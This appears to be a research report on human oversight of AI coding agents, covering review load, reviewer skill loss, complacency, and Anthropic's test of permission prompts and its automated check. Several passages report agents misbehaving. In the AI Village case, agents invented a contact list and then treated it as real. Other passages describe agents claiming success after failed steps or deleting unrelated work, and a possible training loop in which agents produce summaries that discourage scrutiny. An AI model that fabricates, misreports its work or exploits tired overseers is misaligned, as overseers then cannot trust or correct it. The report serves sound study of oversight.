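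If the starting percentages hold for early 2025, the number of changes that nobody reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. This is what we would expect if H is fixed. Comments are an imperfect measure, since a reviewer may read carefully and have nothing to add, or an automated reviewer may have already made the point.

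The firm's experience differs from the model in two ways. First, careful review declined but did not disappear. Even after the load had doubled, about a fifth of changes still drew a written human comment. Second, Romanchuk and Bondar describe people who keep signing off without understanding, but a company under the same pressure can also stop requiring a person for every approval. Late in the period, the firm began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

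The firm kept up, and overall waiting times fell, because fewer changes went through careful review. The slowest tenth of all changes took about 66 hours or more from first edit to completion at the peak in 2025, and less time after that. Careful review was still slower than before the surge. For changes that received a written human comment, the equivalent figure peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge.

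After adjusting for size, pull requests that the firm labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review than others by the same author in the same month. They also drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to completion, so reviewers were evidently not approving AI-written code more readily. But about 90% of pull requests carried the label by the end, so a decline in review across the firm was largely a decline in the review of AI-written code.

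### What a flat revert rate can show

Reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. They should have become more common if weaker review had let many more serious faults through. He and colleagues also checked whether authors had to repair their AI-written changes soon afterwards. Authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix within a week of an AI-written change than of another change, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. They were busier in general, with no clear sign of extra repairs.

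This is fair evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse. It may also be that much of the lost review had never prevented this kind of fault, in which case the firm gave up little protection by automating it.

Reverts per developer still rose about 1.4 times while all pull requests per developer rose about 1.8 times, so the firm had more bad changes to undo even though their share fell. Reverts also miss some faults, because someone has to notice the fault and decide to remove the whole change. Developers often repair a fault with a new change instead, particularly when later work depends on the old one. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew about 2.6 times, faster than pull requests overall, but He and colleagues could not tell whether these fixes addressed old faults or new ones that AI tools had introduced.

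Some faults take a long time to surface. A security weakness may do no harm until an attacker finds it, and payment reminders can go to old addresses for months before a customer complains. He and colleagues had no data on incidents or on how hard the code had become to maintain, and they say they cannot rule out problems with either.

The merge rate is even less informative, because more lenient approval can keep it high whatever the quality of the code. He and colleagues describe it as essentially flat, but it fell from 91% to 85%, so the unmerged share rose from 9% to 15%. Reviewers may have rejected more work, or developers may have abandoned more attempts because each one took less effort with agents.

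### Other evidence on review load and depth

Developers elsewhere describe similar pressure. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 56% said that keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI-assisted coding began, while 22% said it had become easier. The survey also found that 47% more often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted, while 19% did so less often. One developer said of colleagues, "they want an approval, they don't want a review". About 9% of the people contacted took part, so those who struggled with reviews may have been more likely to respond.

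The survey also helps explain why H might fall as G rises. Developers said that pull requests were more often too large and that authors were more often unable to explain their own changes. When the author cannot explain a change, the reviewer has to work out its purpose from the code, which takes longer.

AI review tools did not clearly make it easier to keep up with reviews. Most users said the tools improved the quality and speed of their reviews, but users reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than non-users. Heavy workloads probably led people to adopt the tools, so this difference does not show that the tools made keeping up harder.

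Distrust of AI-written code does not necessarily lead to more checking. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, most reported less initial trust in AI-written pull requests than in human-written ones, but respondents reported a largely similar range of checks for both. These findings are self-reported, so actual behaviour may differ.

Public GitHub records are less consistent. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that 61% of 33,596 pull requests by agents had received no review. But in projects that had both agent and human pull requests, 29% of the agents' pull requests had no review, compared with 35% of those by people. Their counts also imply that a person took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the human ones. The content of people's comments differed more. About a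 quarter of human comments on agents' pull requests gave instructions to an AI tool, compared with fewer than 2% on human-written ones.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that human review of agents' work became more common. The share of merged agent pull requests that no person had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 toward the baseline of about 14% for human pull requests by early 2026. This is a counterexample to the idea that review must decline as agents spread. The open-source setting may explain the result, since maintainers can leave a submission waiting and seldom have to meet an executive's target.

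The result also depends on who counts as a reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues found that for 40% of agent pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had started the agent. Independent review looks more common for agents' work than for human work if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less common if they count as the author.

People who review agents' work may look less closely over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests during 2025. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the later half. Comments on particular lines of code fell by 22% between people's earliest and latest reviews. The longer wait is consistent with a growing queue, but the data show only when a review arrived, not how long the reviewer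 spent reading.

### When agents work together

Agents that pass work to one another can raise G and lower H at the same time. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use "oversight saturation" for the point at which agents act faster and at greater scale than their overseers can follow. In their framework, which the Australian government commissioned, activity compounds as the number of agents grows. If any agent can hand work to any other, five agents form ten pairs and ten agents form 45.

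Each result also takes longer to check because the reasoning behind it is scattered across the agents' separate records. The 7,230-word Magentic-One log would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. In the example above, that is all the time the reviewer has for one change, so reading the log would leave no time to check it.

Reid and colleagues describe how a mistake spread among agents in a public experiment called the AI Village. In mid-2025, several agents were organising an event together when one of them invented a contact list of 93 people. Another created an empty file with the list's name, and the rest took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. An overseer who did not already know this would have had to trace the file back to the agent that created it.

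Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum review load for each reviewer, depending on the risk of the decisions. When the load exceeds that limit, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. The limit achieves little without one of these responses. In the example, a reviewer who stopped at 12 changes a day while the agents kept submitting 40 would have a backlog of 140 changes after a five-day week, nearly 12 working days of review.

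## What overseers are not taught, and what they forget

A reviewer with a full 30 minutes for the invoice change can still miss the payment reminders if they don't know what to look for. Amazon introduced staff training after its December outage, but how much such training improves oversight depends on what it covers. A course on writing good prompts helps a developer who doesn't know how to use an agent, including how to phrase a request, set permissions and read a plan. It doesn't help a developer who does all this fluently but doesn't know where the agent fails, for example that it can repair the code a request mentions and leave related code alone. Nor does it help one who knows that too but no longer remembers how the billing system sends reminders, and so can't judge whether the work is complete.

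### Teaching people to use GPT-4

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports a 2023 experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested how a short course in using AI affects people's judgement. The participants were 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). About half developed a new shoe for a niche market, which involved tasks that GPT-4, then the most capable model available, did well. The other 373 worked on a case that the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. They had to tell a chief executive which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. A spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but details in interview notes changed the answer. GPT-4 reached the wrong conclusion even when it was given both the spreadsheet and the notes.

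The researchers assigned each consultant at random to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and an overview of how to use it. The overview consisted of videos and documents that explained and illustrated effective ways to prompt the model. These were the results for the brand case:

| Group | Correct answer | Average time | Coherence of the argument, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
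| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 with the overview | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

The overview did teach people to use GPT-4. On the shoe tasks, consultants who received it produced slightly better work than those who had only the model. On the brand case, it did not help them notice that the model was wrong. They did about ten percentage points worse than the consultants who had only the model, so the overview may have done harm, but the difference is significant only at the 10% level and chance could explain it.

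Dell'Acqua told MIT Sloan that people would "kind of switch off their brains and follow what AI recommends". The shorter working times fit this explanation but don't prove it, since some consultants may have read the interview notes and then found GPT-4's argument persuasive.

Graders who did not know the correct answer rated the AI-assisted arguments as more coherent, even among consultants who had chosen the wrong brand. A manager who read only the finished recommendation would therefore have seen a mistake argued more coherently than it would have been without AI.

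The experiment used a version of GPT-4 from April 2023 and a single case designed to make it fail, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. A more lasting finding is that the consultants could not tell in advance which tasks the model would do badly. The two sets of tasks looked about equally hard to people. Each new model also changes which tasks are safe to delegate, so a list of GPT-4's weaknesses memorised in 2023 would now be out of date.

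### Letting trainees see the system fail

Long before language models, psychologists tested a more direct way to teach people about a system's limits. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), had engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check the aid by calling up readings such as tank levels and gas flows.

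All the students first spent a session learning to find and repair faults by hand. They then practised with the aid, and the researchers warned everyone that it could fail and told them to cross-check it. During practice, the aid did not respond to two of ten faults for half of the students, and it worked perfectly for the other half.

The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, raised no alarm for the tenth or the thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last. This let the researchers measure both omission errors, which are missing a problem because the system did not report it, and commission errors, which are following a wrong recommendation.

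At the first silent fault, 80% of the students who had only received the warning made an omission error, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid fail. At the second, the figures were 22% and 18%, so the students with only a warning had evidently learned from the first miss. That miss was harmless in a simulation, but on a live billing system it would be a real accident. Training with failures allowed people to learn the lesson beforehand.

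However, seeing the aid miss faults did not make students less likely to follow its wrong diagnosis. About 74% carried out the wrong repair, in nearly equal proportions in the two groups. Bahner, Manzey and Hüper had found the reverse pattern in 2006. Trainees who had seen false diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than trainees who had only received a warning, but did not monitor the system more closely when the aid reported no fault. In both experiments, people became more careful only about the function they had seen fail.

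A fifth of the students who made the wrong repair had looked at every reading they needed to show that the aid's diagnosis was wrong, but they followed it anyway. A rule telling these students to check more would not have helped.

These experiments were small. Bahner and colleagues had 23 usable participants, and the 18% figure represents only two people. The difference at the first silent fault is unlikely to be due to chance, but a moderate effect on commission errors could easily go undetected in groups this small.

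A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The life-support experiments are compatible with this if "prevented" means eliminated. In them, exposure to failures made one kind of error less common, at least the first time it could occur, but did not make people generally resistant to bad advice.

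An agent can fail in more ways than the life-support aid. It may leave out a necessary change, claim success after a step has failed, delete something unrelated to its task, or get the right number by the wrong method, as in the fruit fly analysis. If people's distrust of agents is as specific as the students' distrust of the aid, reviewers need to see examples of each kind of failure. Someone who had practised on faulty calculations might still overlook a missing change. The deployer would also have to update the examples when the model changed.

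Teachers have begun to try something similar with programming students. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), students worked with AI-generated code that contained deliberate bugs. They reported that this gave them practice in reading, tracing and repairing plausible programs, and helped them decide when to prompt the AI again and when to repair the code themselves. A test of later fault-finding would be stronger evidence than these self-reports, because people can feel better prepared without catching more errors.

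### Finding errors in code that someone else wrote

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) measured how many errors people found, but did not test a training course. It compared how well 35 students, academics and professional developers understood code they had produced in different ways. Each participant wrote one short Java program alone and another with an AI chat assistant. For a third task, they only read the description.

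The researchers then planted errors in the two programs and in a finished solution to the third task that the participant had never seen. In a surprise test, participants found 88.5% of the errors in the code they had written alone, 80% in the code they had produced with AI, and 66.9% in the unfamiliar code. They took about twice as long over the unfamiliar code as over their own. About 13% of the errors they marked in the unfamiliar code were false alarms, compared with 2% in their own code and 3% in the AI-assisted code.

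A reviewer who opens an agent's pull request is in much the same position as someone reading the unfamiliar code in the test. The test was easier than real review because the programs were tiny and participants knew they contained errors, but harder because participants could not run the code or look anything up. Even so, missing a third of the errors in a program that fits on one screen is a poor result for a method that many companies treat as their main safeguard.

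Memory explains part of the difference. Participants said they found 59% of the errors in their own code, and 34% of those in the AI-assisted code, because they remembered what they had originally written. A person reviewing an agent's code lacks the rough memory of how it should look that comes from writing it, so they have to work that out from scratch.

AI assistance cut the average programming time from about 25 minutes to 15, but participants did not spend the saved time on extra checks. Screen recordings showed no obvious difference between how they verified the program written with AI and the one written without it. Ten said they had checked the AI's code only superficially, and one described the process as "tests pass, zap, done". Many also did not notice that they understood the AI-assisted code less well. Of the 33 who rated their understanding, 18 gave both programs the same score.

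Participants using the chat assistant in that experiment still had to put the code together themselves. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested an agent that edits files directly. They asked 54 computer science students to build a web game based on tic-tac-toe. One group used the agent, while the others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

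The agent users finished faster than the chatbot users, and their games met more of the requirements, but they scored much lower on questions about their own code. In a final task, everyone had to add features to their game without the agent. The agent users did slightly better on average, but they had started with more complete games, and when Balepur and colleagues accounted for that head start, the chatbot users did better.

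The agent also hid differences in ability. Students who knew more about web programming built better games with the chatbot. With the agent, novices and more knowledgeable students submitted equally good games, although the novices understood their work less. A manager who looked only at the finished games could not have told which students could check them.

The experiment probably overstates the problem for code review. Students had to answer most questions without looking at their code, whereas a reviewer can always open it. The agent users also did clearly worse on three of the four types of question, but not on those about how the game would behave if a piece of code changed, which are arguably the closest to what a reviewer does. Still, the students had supervised the agent, accepting or rejecting its edits and reading its summaries. Those who pasted in the task instructions or accepted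 edits automatically tended to understand the least.

### Skills that people never acquire

Developers learn how code can fail by repairing faults themselves, so they learn less about this when an agent makes the repairs. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) examines what programmers lose when AI helps them learn something new. Anthropic supported the research, and the results are unfavourable to its own kind of product.

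Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 programmers, most of them with at least seven years of experience. None had used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. Half had access to an AI chat assistant that could write the whole solution. All then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others averaged 67%, according to *AI assistance coding skills*, Anthropic's summary of the study. The paper also gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent many minutes writing questions to the assistant.

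The gap was largest on debugging questions, which asked people to identify and explain errors, and smallest on reading code. Shen and Tamkin attribute the debugging gap to practice, since people without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them. This matters for oversight because debugging is the skill a reviewer needs most when an agent is wrong. But the comparison between question types was exploratory, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

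How people used the assistant seemed to matter more than whether they had it. Four people who handed all the coding to the AI finished in an average of 19.5 minutes and scored 39%. Seven who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%, close to the average for people without AI. Two who had it write the code and then questioned it about the result took 24 minutes and scored 86%. These groups were tiny, and because participants chose their own approach, the high scorers may have been more interested in learning.

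Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with agents, because people put less thought into directing them. This is a conjecture, since they tested only a chat assistant. Balepur's experiment gives it some support, but the experiment measured how well people understood one piece of code, not whether they had learned a skill they could use elsewhere.

Earlier research with beginners found no such harm. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), learners with access to an AI code generator wrote more correct code and made fewer errors. They did about as well as other learners on later tests without it, including one a week afterwards. The lesson design may explain the difference. After each task in which they could generate code, the learners had to modify code by hand, so they kept practising throughout. Shen and Tamkin's participants had no such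 exercise and were told to finish as fast as they could.

### Skills that fade without practice

The people in Shen and Tamkin's experiment had no skill with Trio to lose. Deskilling happens to people who were once competent at a task and lose the ability to do it after a machine takes it over. In her 1983 paper *Ironies of automation*, Bainbridge described how operators practise less and know less about the current situation as an automated system takes over more of the work. This leaves them least prepared to intervene when they are most needed.

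This could happen with agents in the billing system. At first, the developer who wrote the reminder code reviews the agent's changes and would notice if one of them left the reminders out. Two years later, the same developer has approved hundreds of changes to billing but written none. The agent now handles the routine work, so the developer gets only the hardest problems, which the agent could not solve, without having practised on easier ones.

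The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article published in July 2026, applies the same reasoning to lawyers who review AI-drafted contracts instead of writing their own. It concludes that a more capable AI system can weaken oversight. This is plausible but does not always follow. If the system makes fewer errors, fewer can still get through even when the reviewer catches a smaller share of them. For example, if an agent's error rate drops from 10% to 2% of changes and the share of errors the reviewer catches drops from 80% to 40%, the share of changes with an uncaught error falls from 2% to 1.2%. Bainbridge's irony is most serious when the remaining errors are the harmful ones.

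Direct evidence that skills fade requires measuring the same people over months or years. Oertel and colleagues cite research by Dahmani and Bohbot that linked habitual use of satellite navigation to poorer spatial memory. For programmers, the closest evidence is *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose records showed stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, except those who had reached elite student competitions, where AI is not allowed.

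These records cannot show that AI caused the slower progress, because people who were already struggling may have turned to AI more often, and the researchers had to infer AI use from patterns of activity. They also found slower growth, not decline. The researchers suggest that some people use AI to replace practice and others to support it, and that competitions without AI select the second group. An employer who sees only AI-assisted output has no such test to separate the two groups.

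Better data are hard to obtain. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that the largest records of how people use AI cover millions of interactions but do not measure learning. The experiments that do measure it include at most about a thousand people.

Fading may also depend on what people expect. Oertel and colleagues describe three experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues, each with 172 participants. People who stored information in an external aid did better on the immediate task but worse on a surprise memory test. The disadvantage almost disappeared when they had to use the aid but knew about the test in advance. Reviewers who expect to explain a change later, or to take over from the agent, might therefore retain more than those who expect only to approve it. This is only a suggestion, because the experiments did not involve supervising an agent.

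### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) claims that "oversight degrades the overseer". It argues that an agent's user has to judge plans, permission requests and finished results while also trying to get their own work done. Judging these well takes skill at the underlying task, awareness of what the agent is doing, and sustained attention. Handing work to the agent gives the user less practice, so their skill fades. Approving steps without taking part in them reduces awareness, and a long series of approvals wears down attention. The user then begins to rely on surface signs of quality, such as a confident summary.

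Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approvals to train and evaluate their systems. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training may favour agents that produce smooth summaries and simplified plans. Users would then approve these even more easily, and developers would record the approvals as successes.

The evidence for the parts of this argument is uneven:

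| Claim | Evidence from agents | Evidence from other systems |
|---|---|---|
| People understand less of what AI produces for them | Balepur and colleagues' experiment with students, in one session | Oertel and colleagues, and Shen and Tamkin, with chat assistants |
| Overseers rely on shortcuts | Interviews with 17 developers, and users' own accounts | Chatbot users who took fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy |
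| Skills fade with long use | Mostly users' own accounts | Bainbridge's argument, satellite navigation, and the Codeforces records |
| Weak approvals train agents to discourage scrutiny | None; Mitchell and colleagues call the loop potential | People's preference for chatbots that agree with them |

The interviews come from *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Passi is an author of that study, *The Oversight Fallacy* and this argument, so the three do not count as independent confirmation. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study in which essay writers who used ChatGPT showed weaker connectivity between brain regions. Oertel and colleagues note that only 18 of the study's 54 participants remained for the last session, in which people who had used ChatGPT wrote without it. Brain connectivity while writing an essay is also very different from the ability to find a fault in an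 agent's work.

The slogan is also broader than the evidence behind it. Nearly all of the studies concern people who let AI do their work, and few concern people whose job is to check the AI's work. Mitchell and colleagues treat the two groups together because an agent's user is usually also its overseer, which is true of many developers. But a developer who writes code in the morning and reviews an agent's changes in the afternoon is still practising, and may even learn from the errors they find. On this evidence, the risk comes from giving up the underlying work, and oversight adds to it mainly by taking up time people used to spend on that work.

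Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise, often across many steps. That makes the task harder, but some people are already adapting. In Oertel and colleagues' interviews, seven participants said they asked for smaller pieces of code at a time, and six spent more time studying what the AI had produced. Another seven avoided AI for hobby projects or when learning something new. These were individual habits, and they would be hard to maintain in a company with a full review queue.

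Mitchell and colleagues partly agree that better explanations and logs will give overseers what they need, but they point out that people seldom study explanations closely and that a wrong explanation can increase misplaced trust. An explanation also cannot replace knowledge of the task. A clear summary of the invoice change would be more useful to a reviewer who remembers the reminder code than to one who has forgotten it.

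For deployers, Mitchell and colleagues propose training on the kinds of error to expect, how to tell a fluent answer from a correct one, and how to recognise when one's own attention is failing. They also want staff to do their underlying work regularly without AI. The World Economic Forum article proposes the same, comparing it to requiring pilots to fly without the autopilot. Neither source tests whether this preserves the ability to catch an agent's errors, or specifies how much practice is enough.

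Such a rule would also be hard to enforce. In the first trial run of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about a quarter still did, despite a more explicit warning. The researchers eventually switched recruitment platforms and used screen recordings to make sure people complied. Those programmers had only a short exercise to finish. A developer whose manager wants twice as many merged changes, as at the firm He and colleagues studied, has a stronger reason to let the agent do the practice too.

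## How good results reduce a reviewer's attention

A skilled reviewer with enough time, the authority to refuse a change and a good memory of the billing code can still overlook missing payment reminders if they stop opening the files. They might read the agent's first forty changes closely and find nothing wrong. Each clean result makes the next check seem less worthwhile, so they read a little less and spend the time on their own work. When the forty-first change leaves out the reminders, they approve it after a glance at the test results.

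Reading less may have been a sensible use of the reviewer's time until that change. Whether it was depends on how much time each check took and how much loss it could be expected to prevent.

### What a check is worth

Suppose checking a change costs $5 of the reviewer's time, a failure that gets through costs $2,000, and checks catch half of all failures. If p is the probability that a change contains a failure, a check saves an average of p × ½ × $2,000 = $1,000 × p. A check therefore saves more than it costs only when p is above 0.5%, or one change in 200.

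The reviewer doesn't know the failure rate, p, and has to estimate it from experience. A simple method, Laplace's rule of succession, treats every failure rate as equally likely at the start. After n runs without a failure, it gives an estimate of 1/(n + 2). The estimate starts at one half, falls to about 8% after ten clean runs and reaches 0.5% after 198, from which point checking is no longer worth the effort.

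A reviewer will stop checking much sooner if other people bear most of the loss. A reviewer who bears only a tenth of it, or $200, gains $100 × p from a check. Checking is then worthwhile only if the failure rate is above 5%, and the estimated rate falls to 5% after 18 clean runs. The company bears the whole loss, so it would want another 180 checks.

The result also depends on how good the check is and how much damage a failure does:

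| Change to the example | Failure rate above which checking pays | Clean runs before checking stops |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 198 |
| The reviewer bears a tenth of the loss | 5% | 18 |
| A check catches a quarter of failures | 1% | 98 |
| A failure costs $200,000 | 0.005% | 19,998 |

The cost of checking can vary just as widely. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, Patrick Hall of the George Washington University School of Business imagines an agent that prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person who takes 11 hours to verify them. At $50 an hour, that check would cost $550. If the other figures in the example stayed the same, checking would save money only if more than 55% of the documents contained a failure.

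The calculation also leads reviewers to stop checking too early. The check catches only half of all failures, so some of the 198 changes that looked clean may have been faulty. If missed failures stay hidden, the estimate should be about twice as high, and checking should continue for about 398 runs.

Suppose the true failure rate is 1%, so a $5 check saves $10 on average. Each check has only a 0.5% chance of finding a failure. About 37% of reviewers would see 198 clean results in a row and stop checking, even though it was still worthwhile. Of reviewers who bear a tenth of the loss, 91% would stop after 18 clean results in a row. Reviewers who stopped would then learn only of failures that caused visible harm.

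### Working with a better or worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua uses a similar model to argue that a more accurate AI can lead to worse decisions. In this model, a person can accept the AI's answer or put in effort, which always leads to the right answer. They accept the AI's answer when the chance that it is wrong is smaller than the burden of the effort, with both measured on the same scale. A more accurate AI meets this condition more often, so the person puts in less effort, and the person and AI together may make more mistakes.

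Assuming that effort always succeeds exaggerates the loss, but Dell'Acqua argues that the tension would remain if effort improved accuracy without guaranteeing success. Reviewers give up accuracy only when they value the saved effort more. As in the invoice example, this becomes a problem when an employer values accuracy more than the reviewer does.

To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to each judge 44 applications for a software engineering job on mathematical ability alone. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so Dell'Acqua knew which judgments were right. He randomly assigned each recruiter either no AI or one that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or almost always. He told them how accurate their AI was and gave them feedback on the first 12 applications. The other 32 counted toward a bonus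 of up to $20 for accuracy.

Recruiters followed the 85% AI's advice about 74% of the time and the 75% AI's advice about 53% of the time. They also spent about ten seconds longer on each application when they had the worse AI. This fits the prediction that people make less effort with a better system. However, recruiters without AI spent 20.2 seconds per application, only about a second more than those with the 85% AI, and chance could explain that difference. People therefore worked harder when they knew that their AI was weaker, but the better AI didn't clearly reduce effort below the level without AI.

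The evidence on accuracy is weaker. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from Dell'Acqua's results that recruiters made the right decision 75.4% of the time with the worse AI, 74.4% with the better one and 72.3% without AI. The difference between the two AI groups could easily be due to chance (p was about 0.5). Recruiters with the worse AI had a clearer advantage on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with their confidence in it, but p was still between 0.05 and 0.06.

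Collins also points out that recruiters with the better AI would have scored 85% if they had accepted all its advice. They scored lower because they overruled it at the wrong times, so making them more sceptical would not necessarily have helped. Even recruiters with the almost perfect AI rejected about 15% of its recommendations.

Collins doubts that the accuracy difference would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the findings on time and effort. The instructions differed in wording as well as in the stated percentages, with the better AI described as having made "a few mistakes" and the worse one "some mistakes". Recruiters also knew their AI's accuracy before they started, so the experiment mainly shows how people respond to a system's reputation and is weaker evidence about what happens after a long run of good results.

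### When attention moves to other work

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments on how attention changes while people use a system. The 40 participants used a flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. An automated system monitored the gauges and corrected faults, and the participants had to catch any that it missed. The system caught a constant share of the faults for some participants, while for others its reliability alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

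After about 20 minutes, people using a system with constant reliability detected substantially fewer of its failures than people using one whose reliability varied, but only when they also had to steer and manage fuel by hand. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very well whether or not the reliability varied. Complacency here depended on having other work to do, as developers do when they review an agent's changes between their own tasks.

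An earlier report by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, gives more detail about an experiment of this kind with 24 adults. The participants worked through 12 ten-minute blocks, each with 16 faults. The system caught 14 of them at high reliability and nine at low reliability. The researchers told all the participants that the system was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it.

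People whose system varied in reliability detected more than 80% of its failures after the fourth block, while detection stayed low among people whose system had constant reliability. Detection did not differ significantly between constant systems that missed two faults in every block and those that missed seven, but the groups were small, so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed. Still, the result doesn't fit a simple account in which good results make people relax, because people also detected few failures when the system performed poorly, missing seven of 16 faults.

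Parasuraman and colleagues draw on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they repeatedly encounter it in the same way. Varying reliability may have kept participants from forming such a view. The feedback may also have contributed, because participants received it only for correct responses, and a missed fault corrected itself after ten seconds. The participants who missed the most faults therefore had the fewest signs that they were missing any. Code reviewers face the same difficulty, since the review log doesn't record the faults they overlook.

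### Looking and still missing the fault

Reviewers may miss more faults as faults become rarer, even if they open every file. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) recounts a 2005 visual search study by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of the targets when half the searches contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

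The effect also occurs when people search without automated advice, so it doesn't require trust in a machine. But a better agent makes faults rarer, which moves the reviewer closer to the 1% condition. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016) describes a similar case in breast cancer screening, where only three or four of every 1,000 women screened in North America have the disease. Doctors can study an X-ray for as long as they like, just as reviewers can with a pull request. In the flight simulator, the faults disappeared after ten seconds. The effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport security staff, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026).

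Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to search for targets that appeared either 10% or 50% of the time. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they attribute most misses of rare targets to searchers' attention drifting from the task. If they are right, a reviewer can have code open on the screen without examining it, so a log of opened files would not prove that anyone had checked them.

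Simple remedies for missing rare targets have had little success. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) describes seven that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only one helped people find more of the rare targets. It gave them short bursts of searching in which targets were common and they received feedback, but it also caused more false alarms.

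Financial incentives can help keep reviewers attentive, but their effect is limited. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023), people detected rare targets better when those targets carried a higher reward, but a target's frequency had a stronger effect than its reward. In the invoice example, making the reviewer bear more of the loss would give them a reason to keep checking longer, but each check could still catch fewer failures than before. If the share of failures caught fell from half to a quarter, checking would stop being worthwhile after 98 clean runs instead of 198.

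Even so, fewer faults may get through in total, as can also happen when reviewers lose skill while the agent improves. At Wolfe's miss rates, people would miss 35 targets in 1,000 searches if half the searches contained one, compared with three if only 1% did. But a company that measured its reviewers' success when the agent failed often would overestimate the share of failures they catch now that failures are rarer.

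### Approving an agent's commands

In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of how well people notice a dangerous command among an agent's permission prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because the study changed only the text on the screen.

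The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check, which blocks actions it classes as dangerous, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The check blocked 800 that testers had approved, while testers caught only six that the check would have allowed. A company using both would therefore have stopped 943 commands and let 110 through.

The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Complacency would produce such a drop, but it may not be the whole explanation. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who had answered 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start.

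About 83% of testers approved the command even when it appeared early in a session, before a long run of harmless prompts could have made them complacent. They may have picked up the habit of approving prompts in other tools, not recognised the danger, or assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. They were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose beyond their standing in the study, like the reviewer who bears only a small part of the loss. Developers working near their own live database might be more careful.

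Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it published the study in the announcement that made its automated check the default. The 89% also applies to commands chosen to be clearly dangerous. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the check missed 17% of 52 real agent actions that went further than the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. Simon Willison, an independent developer, accepts that people tire of confirming actions but points out that the newer check still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

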